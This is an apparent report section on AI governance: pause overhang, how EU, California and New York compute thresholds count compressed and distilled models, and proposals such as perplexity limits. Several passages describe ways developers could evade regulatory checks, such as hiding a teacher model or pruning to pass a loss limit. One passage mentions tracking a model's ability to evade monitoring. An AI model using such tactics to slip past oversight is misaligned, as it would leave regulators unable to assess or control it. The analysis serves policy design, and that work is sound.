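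### Would a pause let slack build up?

Some people argue that pausing AI development would be dangerous because progress would speed up sharply when the pause ended. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* models this argument mathematically. In the model, capability is the sum of the logarithms of money invested, computation per dollar, and software efficiency (capability per unit of computation). Takeoff starts when this sum reaches a fixed level.

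Now suppose a pause on efficiency research leaves software a hundred times less efficient than it would have been. Takeoff then starts later, once more spending and better hardware have made up that factor of a hundred. But it goes faster, because developers by then have larger computers, which can run more copies of the AI, and those copies have a hundred times more efficiency left to find.

In a related example, tripling the rate at which investment grows towards its limit before takeoff raises the maximum speed of takeoff from 24 to 52 orders of magnitude a year. These speeds are only illustrations, because the author chose some parameters arbitrarily. Most of the increase comes from the larger number of copies. Without that effect in the model, the speed rises only from 25.5 to 28.

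The calculation applies to a pause that stops efficiency research. Most proposals would instead limit large training runs, which would give developers a strong incentive to compress their existing models and train better small ones. Slack in the models would shrink during such a pause, while unused hardware might accumulate. The calculation's author makes a similar point about open models, whose developers work on efficiency because they mostly lack the hardware to build larger systems.

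How much the unused hardware matters depends on how quickly developers could catch up. Eth and Davidson estimate that the training compute of leading models grows about 4-fold a year. If developers caught up fully after a two-year pause, training compute would immediately increase 16-fold. If progress resumed at the old rate instead, the labs would stay two years behind where they would have been without the pause.

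AI Impacts expects something in between, and gives reasons to doubt that progress would fully catch up after a pause. A lab learns from each large training run how to do the next, so a 10²⁸ FLOP run goes better if the lab did a 10²⁷ FLOP run a year earlier. AI products also bring in money, data and staff, and AI tools speed up research. A pause would weaken all of these effects. It would probably also slow progress in chips, since AI is one of their main markets.

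Other technologies offer few examples of catch-up after a pause. The closest is the land speed record, which stood still during the Second World War while engineers developed jet engines for aircraft. When drivers put jet engines in cars in 1963, the record rose very fast for two years but didn't quite return to its old trend before stalling again. Temporary bans are rarely lifted all at once. Biologists stopped some genetic engineering experiments in 1974 and resumed them under strict guidelines, some of which still apply.

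*If Anyone Builds It* rejects the related argument that labs should race ahead so that no spare hardware builds up. Sam Altman of OpenAI used that argument in 2023 and then rushed to build far more computing hardware, which creates the overhang. The supplement also argues that using all the hardware wouldn't guarantee gradual change, because a small increase in intelligence can have very large effects, as it did between chimpanzees and humans.

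A pause would cause a jump only if it ended suddenly and progress could then catch up. AI Impacts therefore suggests that governments decide in advance what comes after a limit on training compute, such as a ceiling that rises gradually or safety tests for each large run. With a rising ceiling, labs would start using the stored-up hardware over several years.

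## How do current compute thresholds count compressed models?

Compressing a model usually takes very little compute compared with training it. A law with a compute threshold will therefore miss most compressed models unless it counts the compute used to train the original. The European Union counts that compute when the new model reuses the original's weights, but not when the original was only a distillation teacher. California has a higher threshold and a much shorter definition, which New York will also use from January 2027.

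### The EU's two thresholds

The EU's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, usually the company that develops it and releases it in the EU under its own name. Every provider must keep technical documentation, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. If the model has "systemic risk", the provider must also evaluate it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against cyberattacks.

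Article 51 of the Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The lower threshold comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain how the Commission will apply the Act. The Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if training took more than 10²³ FLOP and the model can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video.

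Both thresholds allow exceptions. A model that can only transcribe speech isn't general-purpose, however much compute it took to train. The provider of a model above 10²⁵ FLOP can argue that the model isn't among the most advanced, but has to supply the evidence. The Commission can also designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOP if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models.

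Small models can pass the lower threshold if they train on enough text. One of the Commission's examples has 600 million parameters and took 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP to train, because its developer used 36 trillion tokens. Another example, with 3.8 billion parameters, took only 7.5 × 10²² FLOP.

The Commission approved the guidelines on 18 July 2025. They aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. The EU amended the Act in 2026, but the amending regulation, published on EUR-Lex, doesn't change Articles 51 to 55, which contain the threshold and the providers' duties. The Commission can still adjust the threshold if neither the European Parliament nor the Council objects. The law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* confirms that the duties for general-purpose models still apply and weren't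 delayed.

The threshold figure dates from 2023. In April, Bertuzzi (2026), *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it, but that the Commission hadn't committed to an update. Enforcement has since begun. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce these duties. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

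### What goes into the EU count

For the 10²⁵ threshold, providers should count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. The annex to the guidelines gives examples.

| Compute used for | Does it count? |
|---|---|
| Training the model, including fine-tuning | Yes |
| Training existing weights that the new model starts from or merges | Yes |
| Generating training data that isn't public, including discarded samples | Yes |
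| Generating training data that is public | No |
| Training a distillation teacher | No |
| Training a reward model or other auxiliary model | No |
| Testing the finished model | No |
| Experiments that only teach the researchers something | No |

The second row covers pruned models. A pruned model starts from its parent's weights, so its count includes all of the parent's training compute, with no reduction for deleted weights, plus any compute used for retraining. By this rule, the smallest Ministral has a higher count than its parent, although it has 87.5% fewer parameters.

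Pruning could even push a model over the threshold. Suppose a company trains a 100-billion-parameter model on 16 trillion tokens, which takes 9.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. It then prunes the model to half the size and retrains it on 2 trillion tokens, which adds 6 × 10²³ FLOP and brings the total to 1.02 × 10²⁵. The pruned model is over the threshold even though it is smaller and probably weaker than the original, which was under it. The company would have to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the pruned model will cross the threshold.

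Storing or training a model in fewer bits doesn't lower the count, because the Commission counts every operation equally, regardless of precision. Training Nvidia's 12-billion-parameter test model on 10 trillion tokens took 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP by the 6PD rule in both the 4-bit and 8-bit versions.

Providers can calculate the total from the model's design, using 6PD for large dense models, or from the hardware:

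C = N × L × H × U,

where N is the number of chips, L the time in seconds, H the chip's peak speed and U the share of that speed actually used. Since all operations count equally, H should be the speed at the precision used in training. U matters a lot too. For Llama 3 8B, 1.3 million H100 hours at the 50% utilization that the Commission assumes in its examples would give 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about three times the 6PD figure. The Commission expects estimates to be accurate within 30%, so a provider that uses this method needs to measure its utilization.

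The count for the 10²³ threshold is narrower. It includes only compute that directly contributes to updating the model's weights, so it excludes compute used to generate training data.

### Do distilled models inherit the original's compute?

The law firm DLA Piper interprets the guidelines to mean that the compute total for a distilled or quantized version of a model trained with more than 10²³ FLOP must include the original's compute, so small versions of a general-purpose model are still general-purpose models. That seems to contradict the annex, which leaves out the compute used to train a distillation teacher.

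Quantized copies present no conflict because they reuse the original's weights. DLA Piper doesn't cite a passage for distilled models, but it probably relied on the section about a model's lifecycle. The Commission says in that section that distillation and quantization are among the techniques that make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins, so it treats everything a provider develops from a model after the large pretraining run as the same model.

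The Commission says that a model's lifecycle begins with a large pretraining run, and a student that starts from random weights and trains on trillions of tokens has its own. The annex also directly excludes the compute used to train the teacher. If every student inherited that compute through the lifecycle section, the exclusion would help only companies that distil someone else's model, but the annex doesn't limit it to them.

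The better reading is that a distilled model's compute includes the original's if it starts from the original's weights, as in Nvidia's Minitron method, but not if it starts from random weights. When a company trains a new small network only briefly on its large model's outputs, it is still open to dispute whether that training is a large pretraining run under the current wording.

DLA Piper's advice concerns the 10²³ FLOP threshold, where the disagreement often makes no difference. Training a 30-billion-parameter student on 5 trillion tokens takes 9 × 10²³ FLOP, which exceeds that threshold even without counting the teacher's compute. At the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold, the two readings can give opposite answers.

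### When another company modifies the model

The lifecycle rule covers only changes that the original provider makes or commissions. If another company modifies the model, the European Commission treats that company as the provider of a new model only when the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative threshold is a third of the original model's training compute, so a company that uses more than that on its modification normally becomes a provider.

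The limit is relative because the same retraining takes more compute on a larger model. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original's compute, it uses a third of the relevant threshold instead, which is 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10²² for other general-purpose models.

If the original model had systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified model has it too, and the modifier takes on the full set of provider duties. Otherwise, the modifier's documentation, copyright policy and training summary only need to cover the modification.

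Compressing a model rarely takes close to a third of the compute used to train the original. Nvidia used a little over 1% of Llama 3.1 8B's training compute to cut the model down to 4.5 billion parameters. The Commission says that few modifications may currently meet the one-third criterion, but it expects more to do so as companies use more compute to modify models.

Much smaller modifications can still change what a model can do. DLA Piper reports seeing this when institutions fine-tuned open models, and DeepSeek's distilled reasoning models are another example. Even if each of the 800,000 samples from R1 was 10,000 tokens long, generating them and training the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on them once would take about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP. That is less than a tenth of 1% of Qwen's original training compute, yet the distilled model's AIME score was 91% of R1's. Since the one-third figure is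 only an indicator, the Commission could decide that such a change is significant.

### One parent and three smaller models

Suppose company A trains a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens and publishes the weights. The training takes 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about as much as Meta used for its largest Llama 3 model, so the Act presumes that the model poses systemic risk. Company B, which is unrelated to A, can download the model and change it.

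If A makes a 4-bit copy of its model, the copy counts as the same model under the lifecycle rule, and A's duties extend to it. If B makes the copy, B uses a tiny fraction of the 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP that would normally make B a provider. A remains responsible for its own model, but the guidelines don't clearly require either company to test B's copy. Kadadekar's and Kaya's experiments suggest that someone should test it, because 4-bit copies of the same model differed in how often they refused harmful requests.

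**A half-size model.** Suppose either company prunes the parent to 200 billion parameters and retrains it on 1 trillion tokens, with the parent as teacher:

- training the smaller model: 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹² = 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP;
- running the teacher on the same text: 2 × (4 × 10¹¹) × 10¹² = 0.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The annex doesn't mention a teacher model that only reads text, but the compute used to run it contributes to the smaller model's capabilities, so it probably counts under the general rule. The total, including the parent's training, is then 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If A makes the half-size model, the model keeps its systemic-risk status. If B makes it, the modification uses only 6% of the parent's compute, so B normally has no provider duties. B would have to retrain on more than 6 trillion tokens to pass the threshold of one third of the parent's compute.

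**A new student.** Now suppose a company trains a 30-billion-parameter model from random weights on 5 trillion tokens. The parent wrote 1 trillion of them, and the company keeps that text private:

- training the student: 6 × (3 × 10¹⁰) × (5 × 10¹²) = 0.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP;
- writing the text: 2 × (4 × 10¹¹) × 10¹² = 0.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The student's total is 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a sixth of the systemic-risk threshold, because the 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP used to train the parent doesn't count. Whichever company releases the student is its provider and has only the basic duties. If it publishes the student under a free and open-source licence and doesn't charge for it, it is also exempt from the documentation duty and needs only the copyright policy and the training summary.

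| Version | Compute that counts | If A makes it | If B makes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit copy | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | Systemic-risk duties for A | Normally no provider duties for B |
| Half-size model | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Systemic-risk duties for A | Normally no provider duties for B |
| New student | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | Basic duties for A | Basic duties for B |

The student's compute total depends on how the company uses the parent. If the parent writes 10 trillion tokens and the company keeps only the best tenth, the compute used to generate the discarded text also counts, and the total rises to 8.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just below the 10²⁵ threshold. If the student instead learns from the parent's probabilities for every token, and running the parent counts, each training token adds 9.8 × 10¹¹ FLOP, more than four fifths of it from the parent. The student then passes the threshold after about 10 trillion tokens.

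A very capable student could have systemic risk even below the compute threshold, since the Act's test is whether a model's capabilities match those of the most advanced models. But the Commission says that, until it adopts other benchmarks, providers must notify it only about models that meet the compute criteria. The Commission would therefore have to discover such a student's capabilities itself or hear about them from the Act's scientific panel.

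### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 with the same thresholds. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) quotes the definition of a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations". The definition therefore covers low-precision integer arithmetic.

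New York and California set their frontier-model threshold at 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's systemic-risk threshold, so neither the 400-billion-parameter parent nor any of its smaller versions would be a frontier model in either state. The law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* explains that the training compute count includes later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. A model that finishes its first training run at 9 × 10²⁵ operations becomes a frontier model if reinforcement learning adds more than 10²⁵.

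Suppose a parent model took 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train. On a natural reading, its developer's own 4-bit or pruned versions are still frontier models, because their weights come from that training. The developer must also publish a new transparency report before deploying a substantially modified version, which might include a heavily pruned one. A student trained from random weights with 10²⁴ operations uses only 1% of the 10²⁶ needed to qualify as a frontier model. The definition of a frontier model refers to training and later modifications, so it is less clear whether text written by a teacher counts.

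The duties fall on whoever trained the frontier model, and the heaviest ones only on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A company that rounds someone else's weights to 4 bits hasn't trained anything, so it probably has no duties under either law. The answer is less clear for a company that prunes and retrains a frontier model. Cooley advises companies that retrain or materially modify such models to check whether the laws apply to them.

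New York originally dealt with distillation directly. The version that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 defined a frontier model in two ways:

- a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a compute cost above $100 million;
- a model derived from a frontier model through knowledge distillation, at a compute cost above $5 million.

The original law's distillation clause would have covered a frontier model's student once the student's compute cost passed $5 million. If hardware that performs 100 trillion operations a second rents for a dollar an hour, that buys about 1.8 × 10²⁴ operations. The clause would probably have missed the student with 10²⁴ operations, but it could have covered one with 3 × 10²⁴, which is 3% of the compute in the first definition. Hochul had signed the law on the condition that legislators would amend it. The amendment she signed on 27 March 2026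 removed both the cost test and the distillation clause, and adopted California's definition almost word for word. The amended law covers a student only if it passes 10²⁶ operations itself.

Federal law could still change these definitions. In March 2026 the White House was urging Congress to override state AI laws. Members of Congress have since proposed the FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts, but none is law.

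## How should compute thresholds allow for removable capacity?

Regulators use compute thresholds because they can't examine every model. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler give the usual case for them in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable and therefore riskier, developers can estimate training compute before training starts, and outsiders can check it. Heim and Koessler recommend thresholds only as a first filter. A model above the threshold gets tests and a risk assessment, and the results help determine which safeguards it needs.

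Sara Hooker is much more sceptical in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), arguing that a fixed threshold is likely to fail because the link between compute and risk is uncertain and changes fast. She also argues that many techniques greatly improve a model without adding to its training FLOP. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, adds that the laws assume developers improve models mainly by scaling up pretraining, while the leading labs are turning to longer reasoning.

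The two sides disagree less than they seem to, since a first filter can be rough. It fails only if many dangerous models fall below the threshold, which depends on whether developers have found ways to reduce the compute needed to run models or the compute needed to train them.

### Cheaper to run or cheaper to train?

Compression reduces the cost of running a model but doesn't change how much compute its training took, so a 4-bit copy of a model above the threshold is still above it. More people can run the copy, though, and in more places. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, notes that a frontier model already needs only a few chips to run, and compression reduces that number further. The threshold still works, but regulators have more copies to track.

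Reducing training compute weakens a threshold more, because a new model can match a covered one while staying below the threshold. This may already be happening. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, disclosed in December 2026 that most of that year's Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, each took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and often far less (reported in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026)). California and New York set their thresholds at 10²⁶ FLOP, though some of these models may still cross them if McCandlish's figure leaves out fine-tuning or reinforcement learning.

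Pruning and quantization mainly make models cheaper to run. Distillation can also make a good model much cheaper to train, at least for a company that doesn't have to pay for the teacher.

The main proposals for dealing with these savings differ in what they cover and in what someone would have to check.

| Change to the rules | Would newly cover | Would still miss | What someone has to check |
|---|---|---|---|
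| Count teachers | Students of covered models | Efficient models without a teacher | Where the training text came from |
| Lower the line | Efficient models and larger students | Anything below the new line | Many more training runs |
| Add inference compute | Modest models that reason at great length | Efficient models that answer briefly | How people use each model |
| Test capabilities | Any able model, however it was made | Abilities the tests don't bring out | Each model, after training |
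| Put duties on companies | All models from large developers | Small developers and people who modify open models | Revenue or spending |
| Put duties on deployment | Models offered as a service | Models on people's own machines | Customers and their use of the service |

### Counting the teachers

In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) describe a developer that trains a teacher above the threshold, never releases it, and sells only a distilled student that falls below it. They suggest that a law could cover every student whose teacher is above the threshold, however little compute the student took. The alternative they suggest is a threshold about ten times lower for distilled models, which would be 10²⁴ FLOP in the EU.

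The teacher rule would have covered none of the students of DeepSeek's R1, because R1 itself took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the EU's threshold. The lower threshold would have covered the Qwen students with 14 and 32 billion parameters, which took roughly 1.5 and 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly all of it in Qwen's original training. It would have missed the 7-billion-parameter student, which took about 0.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and scored six times as high as GPT-4o on the AIME competition.

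The factor of ten is also poorly supported. Pistillo and Villalobos base it partly on student models about a tenth the size of their teachers, and their other examples range from 2.5 to 50 times less compute. These figures exclude the compute used to train the teacher. When Busbridge and colleagues included it, distillation never beat ordinary training.

Fine-tuning is harder to include in a compute threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos would count it only when it uses more than 15% of the original training compute. By the scaling law they use, 14.4% more compute lowers the loss by 2%, which is about the smallest improvement that can be distinguished from noise. But that law describes more training of the same kind, and a small amount of fine-tuning on well-chosen data can improve a model far more, as R1's samples did for the Qwen models.

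The teacher rule also covers too much. A small student that only sorts emails would be subject to the same requirements as a frontier model if it learned from one. A workable rule would need a minimum size for the student, like the $5 million floor in New York's original distillation clause, and a minimum amount of teaching. Without a minimum amount of teaching, almost every new model could count as a student of some large one, because so much of the ordinary web text used for training now comes from AI.

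### Students that don't name their teachers

In 2026 several American laboratories, including Anthropic and OpenAI, complained that competitors were collecting their models' answers on a large scale, without permission, to train models of their own. The complaints are partly commercial, since a rival that trains on a company's model saves much of the cost of developing one. The practice they describe is also a problem for any rule about a model's ancestry, because such a rule relies on the student model's developer to name the teacher model. A developer that used a teacher without permission would have to admit that as well as take on extra duties.

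The teacher's owner can't easily supply the missing evidence. It can see accounts and questions, but not what happens to the answers. DeepSeek used 800,000 samples to train its students. If those were spread over 10,000 accounts, each would get 80 answers, which looks like ordinary use. Similar answers don't prove much either, since a model can learn to write like another from text that the other model's users have posted online.

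Even an honest developer may not know whether its teacher model was above the threshold, because companies with closed models seldom publish their training compute. A law could presume that the best closed models are above the threshold unless their owners show otherwise. It could also require companies to report suspected mass collection of their models' outputs, though they would then have to monitor their customers more closely.

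An ancestry rule is much easier to apply within one company, which has the teacher, the student and the records of both. Applying it there would deal with the unreleased teacher, provided someone checks. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that current regimes rely on developers' own figures, and that no regulator has an independent technical way to verify them or to detect distillation used to get around a threshold. Nvidia's H100 chips already contain counters that track operations, but Nvidia designed them for debugging, and an owner could tamper with them.

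### Moving the line

Some proposals would raise the compute threshold and others would lower it. Ansari cites a recommendation by Erben and colleagues to raise the EU's threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP and review it regularly. Leading developers use more compute every year, so a fixed threshold covers more and more models that are no longer exceptional. But a given ability also takes less compute every year, which is a reason to lower the threshold. The choice depends on the law's purpose: the threshold should rise with the largest training runs if the aim is to find the most advanced models, but fall as methods improve if the aim is to find every model that could help someone make a biological weapon.

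Lowering a compute threshold over time becomes impractical fairly soon. If the compute needed for an ability falls threefold each year, which is the low end of the estimates, a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP has to drop to about 1.2 × 10²³ after four years. The European Commission's example of a general-purpose model with 600 million parameters would then exceed the threshold for systemic risk.

Pistillo and Villalobos counted fewer than 20 organisations with models above 10²⁵ FLOP at the end of 2024 and fewer than 40 with models above 10²⁴. Lowering the threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁴ would therefore have been manageable. But they found hundreds of models above 10²³. Ansari cites a warning by Puri that limits low enough to block miniature systems would disrupt a great deal of harmless academic and business work.

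### Adding inference compute

Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, offers a rule of thumb that a tenfold increase in inference compute is worth about a fivefold (10^0.7) increase in pretraining compute. By this rule, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP and run with 10,000 times the usual inference compute would perform like one trained with about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which Ord rounds to 10²⁷.

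Making a model cheaper to run does weaken a threshold here. If a company halves the cost of running its model and spends the saving on twice as much reasoning, the effect under Ord's rule is equivalent to using 1.6 times the training compute, but the threshold doesn't include this gain. The gain is small next to the 10,000-fold increase in the example, though the lower running cost also makes that increase more affordable.

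Pistillo and Villalobos would convert the extra inference into an equivalent amount of training and add it to the total. Ord sees a serious problem with this, because current thresholds regulate dangerous objects, whereas a threshold that includes inference would regulate dangerous uses. The same model could be below the threshold when it drafts a letter and above it when it spends an hour on a hard proof. Its developer couldn't know the total before release, and might never know it if the model's weights are open.

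Ord's possible fix is to cover models above 10²⁶ FLOP, plus those above perhaps 10²⁴ that have been trained to benefit from long reasoning. The rule would again apply to models themselves, but its boundary would be vaguer. Because most leading models now reason at length, it would probably have much the same effect as lowering the threshold to 10²⁴ for all models.

Two practical limits make the problem less urgent than the 10²⁷ figure suggests. Many ways of using more inference stop helping after a point, although Ord notes that labs are quickly finding better ones. Each answer also costs more, so few people can afford to use a model this way for everything.

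### Tests, companies and deployment

A regulator can test a model's capabilities without knowing how it was made. The main difficulty is the number of models. Pistillo and Villalobos report that at the end of 2024 Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Llama alone. At Singh's figure of about 2,160 questions per comparison, checking every Llama variant against its original would take over 170 million answers for a single exam. Testing only the original isn't enough, since compressed copies can behave differently. Tests also come after training, when someone could already steal or leak the weights.

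So regulators still need a way to choose which models to test, and a compute threshold is easy to apply. The EU's combination of a compute threshold and case-by-case designation is sensible in principle, but the Commission may never hear about a capable model below the threshold.

The revenue test in California and New York applies only to developers that have trained a frontier model, so a large company can escape it by training efficiently. A law could drop the compute condition and require any company that spends a certain amount on AI development to test its strongest models, including unreleased ones. Checking a company's spending is easier than reconstructing a training run. The rule would cover both unreleased teacher models and efficient new models. It would miss a small firm that distils someone else's model, and some companies might split up to stay below the spending threshold.

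Requirements on deployment more directly address the lower cost of running a model. Cloud companies could verify customers' identities, keep records and cut off users who try to cause harm. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviews twenty such mechanisms and finds that the technical basis for fifteen already exists in commercial products. But none is adequate against a state that runs the model itself, and someone who has the weights can fine-tune away the model's built-in safeguards. Checking individual requests also intrudes on users' privacy far more than checking a training run does.

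Compression makes these duties less effective because it lets people run larger models on their own machines, where no cloud company sees what they ask.

### Limits by perplexity

Perplexity is a closer measure of ability than compute is. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that labs agree on common limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross each limit until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, then called on 30 November for limits of this kind, with safeguards required before each step up.

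Pachocki's figures are log-perplexities, or losses. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on OpenAI's main evaluation text, GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, and a model at a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at losses between 0.68 and 0.70.

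A limit on loss has a clear advantage over a limit on compute because loss reflects improvements in method that the compute total doesn't, such as one that lets a developer reach a loss of 0.76 with a tenth of the compute. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes someone at METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, who prefers perplexity to compute for this reason. Loss also falls gradually during training, so a developer could watch it and stop at the limit.

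The main reply came from Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, who also led the 2020 work on scaling laws. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks to using it as a limit. The first is that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. The table uses Kaplan's comparisons of OpenAI models, as reported by 凤凰网科技 (2026) in *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* and by Lorica (2026) in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*.

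| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About the same as o1 and o3 | 127 |
| o1 | About the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| o3 | About the same as GPT-4o | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was the more capable model.

Kaplan also warns that developers could make the loss look worse without making the model weaker. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes an extreme example, a model that never writes the letter Z. It has infinite perplexity on ordinary text because it gives some tokens a probability of zero, but it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick, but they might struggle with a new training objective or an odd way of splitting text into tokens.

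Kaplan's last objection is that labs would turn to reinforcement learning instead, which may be more likely to teach models unintended behaviour. Kaplan would therefore also track the finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research.

Some evidence suggests that capabilities would keep improving under a limit on loss. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, compared open reasoning models whose base models had the same perplexity. Their capability scores still rose 52% as fast as those of the best open models (range 35 to 75%). If this holds for closed models, which Ivanov says is far from certain, a limit on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress.

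Larsen and colleagues still favour the proposal on balance, because it would gain time and labs could improve the standard later. They would add limits on research into better pretraining methods. Otherwise labs could collect improvements they weren't allowed to use, and progress could jump if the limit ended or a company broke it. This capability overhang would come from unused methods, so it could exist even if no existing model had spare weights.

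### How compressed models would score on perplexity

A good 4-bit copy has almost the same loss as its original, so a limit on perplexity would correctly treat the two alike. Pruned models are harder to handle. Deleting half of LLaMA 7B's weights raised its loss by 14%, and fine-tuning reduced that increase to 3%. On Pachocki's scale, a 14% rise would take a model from 0.76 to 0.87, most of the way back to GPT-4, though the comparison is rough because the two sets of figures come from different text. A developer could train a model past the limit in private, prune it until its loss was high enough to pass, and repair much of the damage after the check. Auditors would therefore have to examine the parent model too, which brings back the problem of ancestry.

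A student trained from random weights is simpler to assess by its loss, which reflects what it has learned from any source. But a limit on pretraining loss would miss students like those distilled from R1. The Qwen models had finished pretraining before they were trained on R1's samples, so their official pretraining loss doesn't change however much their reasoning improves.

Measuring the finished student instead wouldn't solve this, because some distillation methods raise the loss by design. In the earlier example, the teacher gave "sofa" and "rug" 49.5% each, and a student trained by on-policy distillation might give "sofa" 98%. On text that follows the teacher's probabilities, the teacher's loss is 0.74 and the student's would be 2.34. Yet the student would nearly always answer "sofa", which is tied for the teacher's most likely answer.

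Predicting ordinary text takes a lot of factual knowledge, and small models tend to keep more of their mathematical ability than of their rare facts. Perplexity would therefore also understate how well a compact reasoning model does the work that most worries regulators. Although it works well for large general models at the end of pretraining, it is a poor measure of the small specialised models that already fall below compute thresholds.

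### Will compute-based control stop working?

Barnett argues that falling training requirements could eventually make any control based on compute ineffective. As training methods improve, governments have to lower the threshold and monitor smaller groups of chips, until at some point a single consumer graphics card might be enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

A chip that performs 100 trillion operations a second does roughly 3 × 10²¹ in a year. If an ability takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today and that requirement falls threefold each year, then in about nine years one such chip could train a model with that ability in a year. If the requirement falls 16-fold each year, the wait would be less than four years. Either rate could slow before then, and part of the faster rate comes from learning from larger models, which someone has to train first.

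Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown gave the main reply in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), which argues that better methods let more people reach an existing level of ability but also let the developers with the most compute go further. New abilities therefore tend to appear first in the largest projects. Evidence that some methods help mainly at large scale supports this. Regulators who watch the biggest developers would then see a dangerous ability early and have some time to prepare before others can copy it.

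Both arguments can be right, because they concern different dangers. Where the danger comes from having the most capable AI, a threshold that moves with the largest training runs could work for a long time. Where it comes from a fixed ability, such as helping someone make a pathogen, a threshold can only delay the spread of that ability, and its value depends on whether society uses the delay to build defences. Distillation shortens the delay, since competitors can train their own models on a new model's answers as soon as they can query it.

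Barnett proposes restricting both large training runs and research that raises general AI capabilities. The aim is to prevent dangerous models from existing at all, because controlling everyone who could run one would be much harder. These restrictions would be far more intrusive than anything in current law, and governments would have to decide which efficiency research to restrict. The same laboratories work on better ways to train small student models, which could undermine a training threshold, and on better 4-bit formats for finished models, which would barely affect one.
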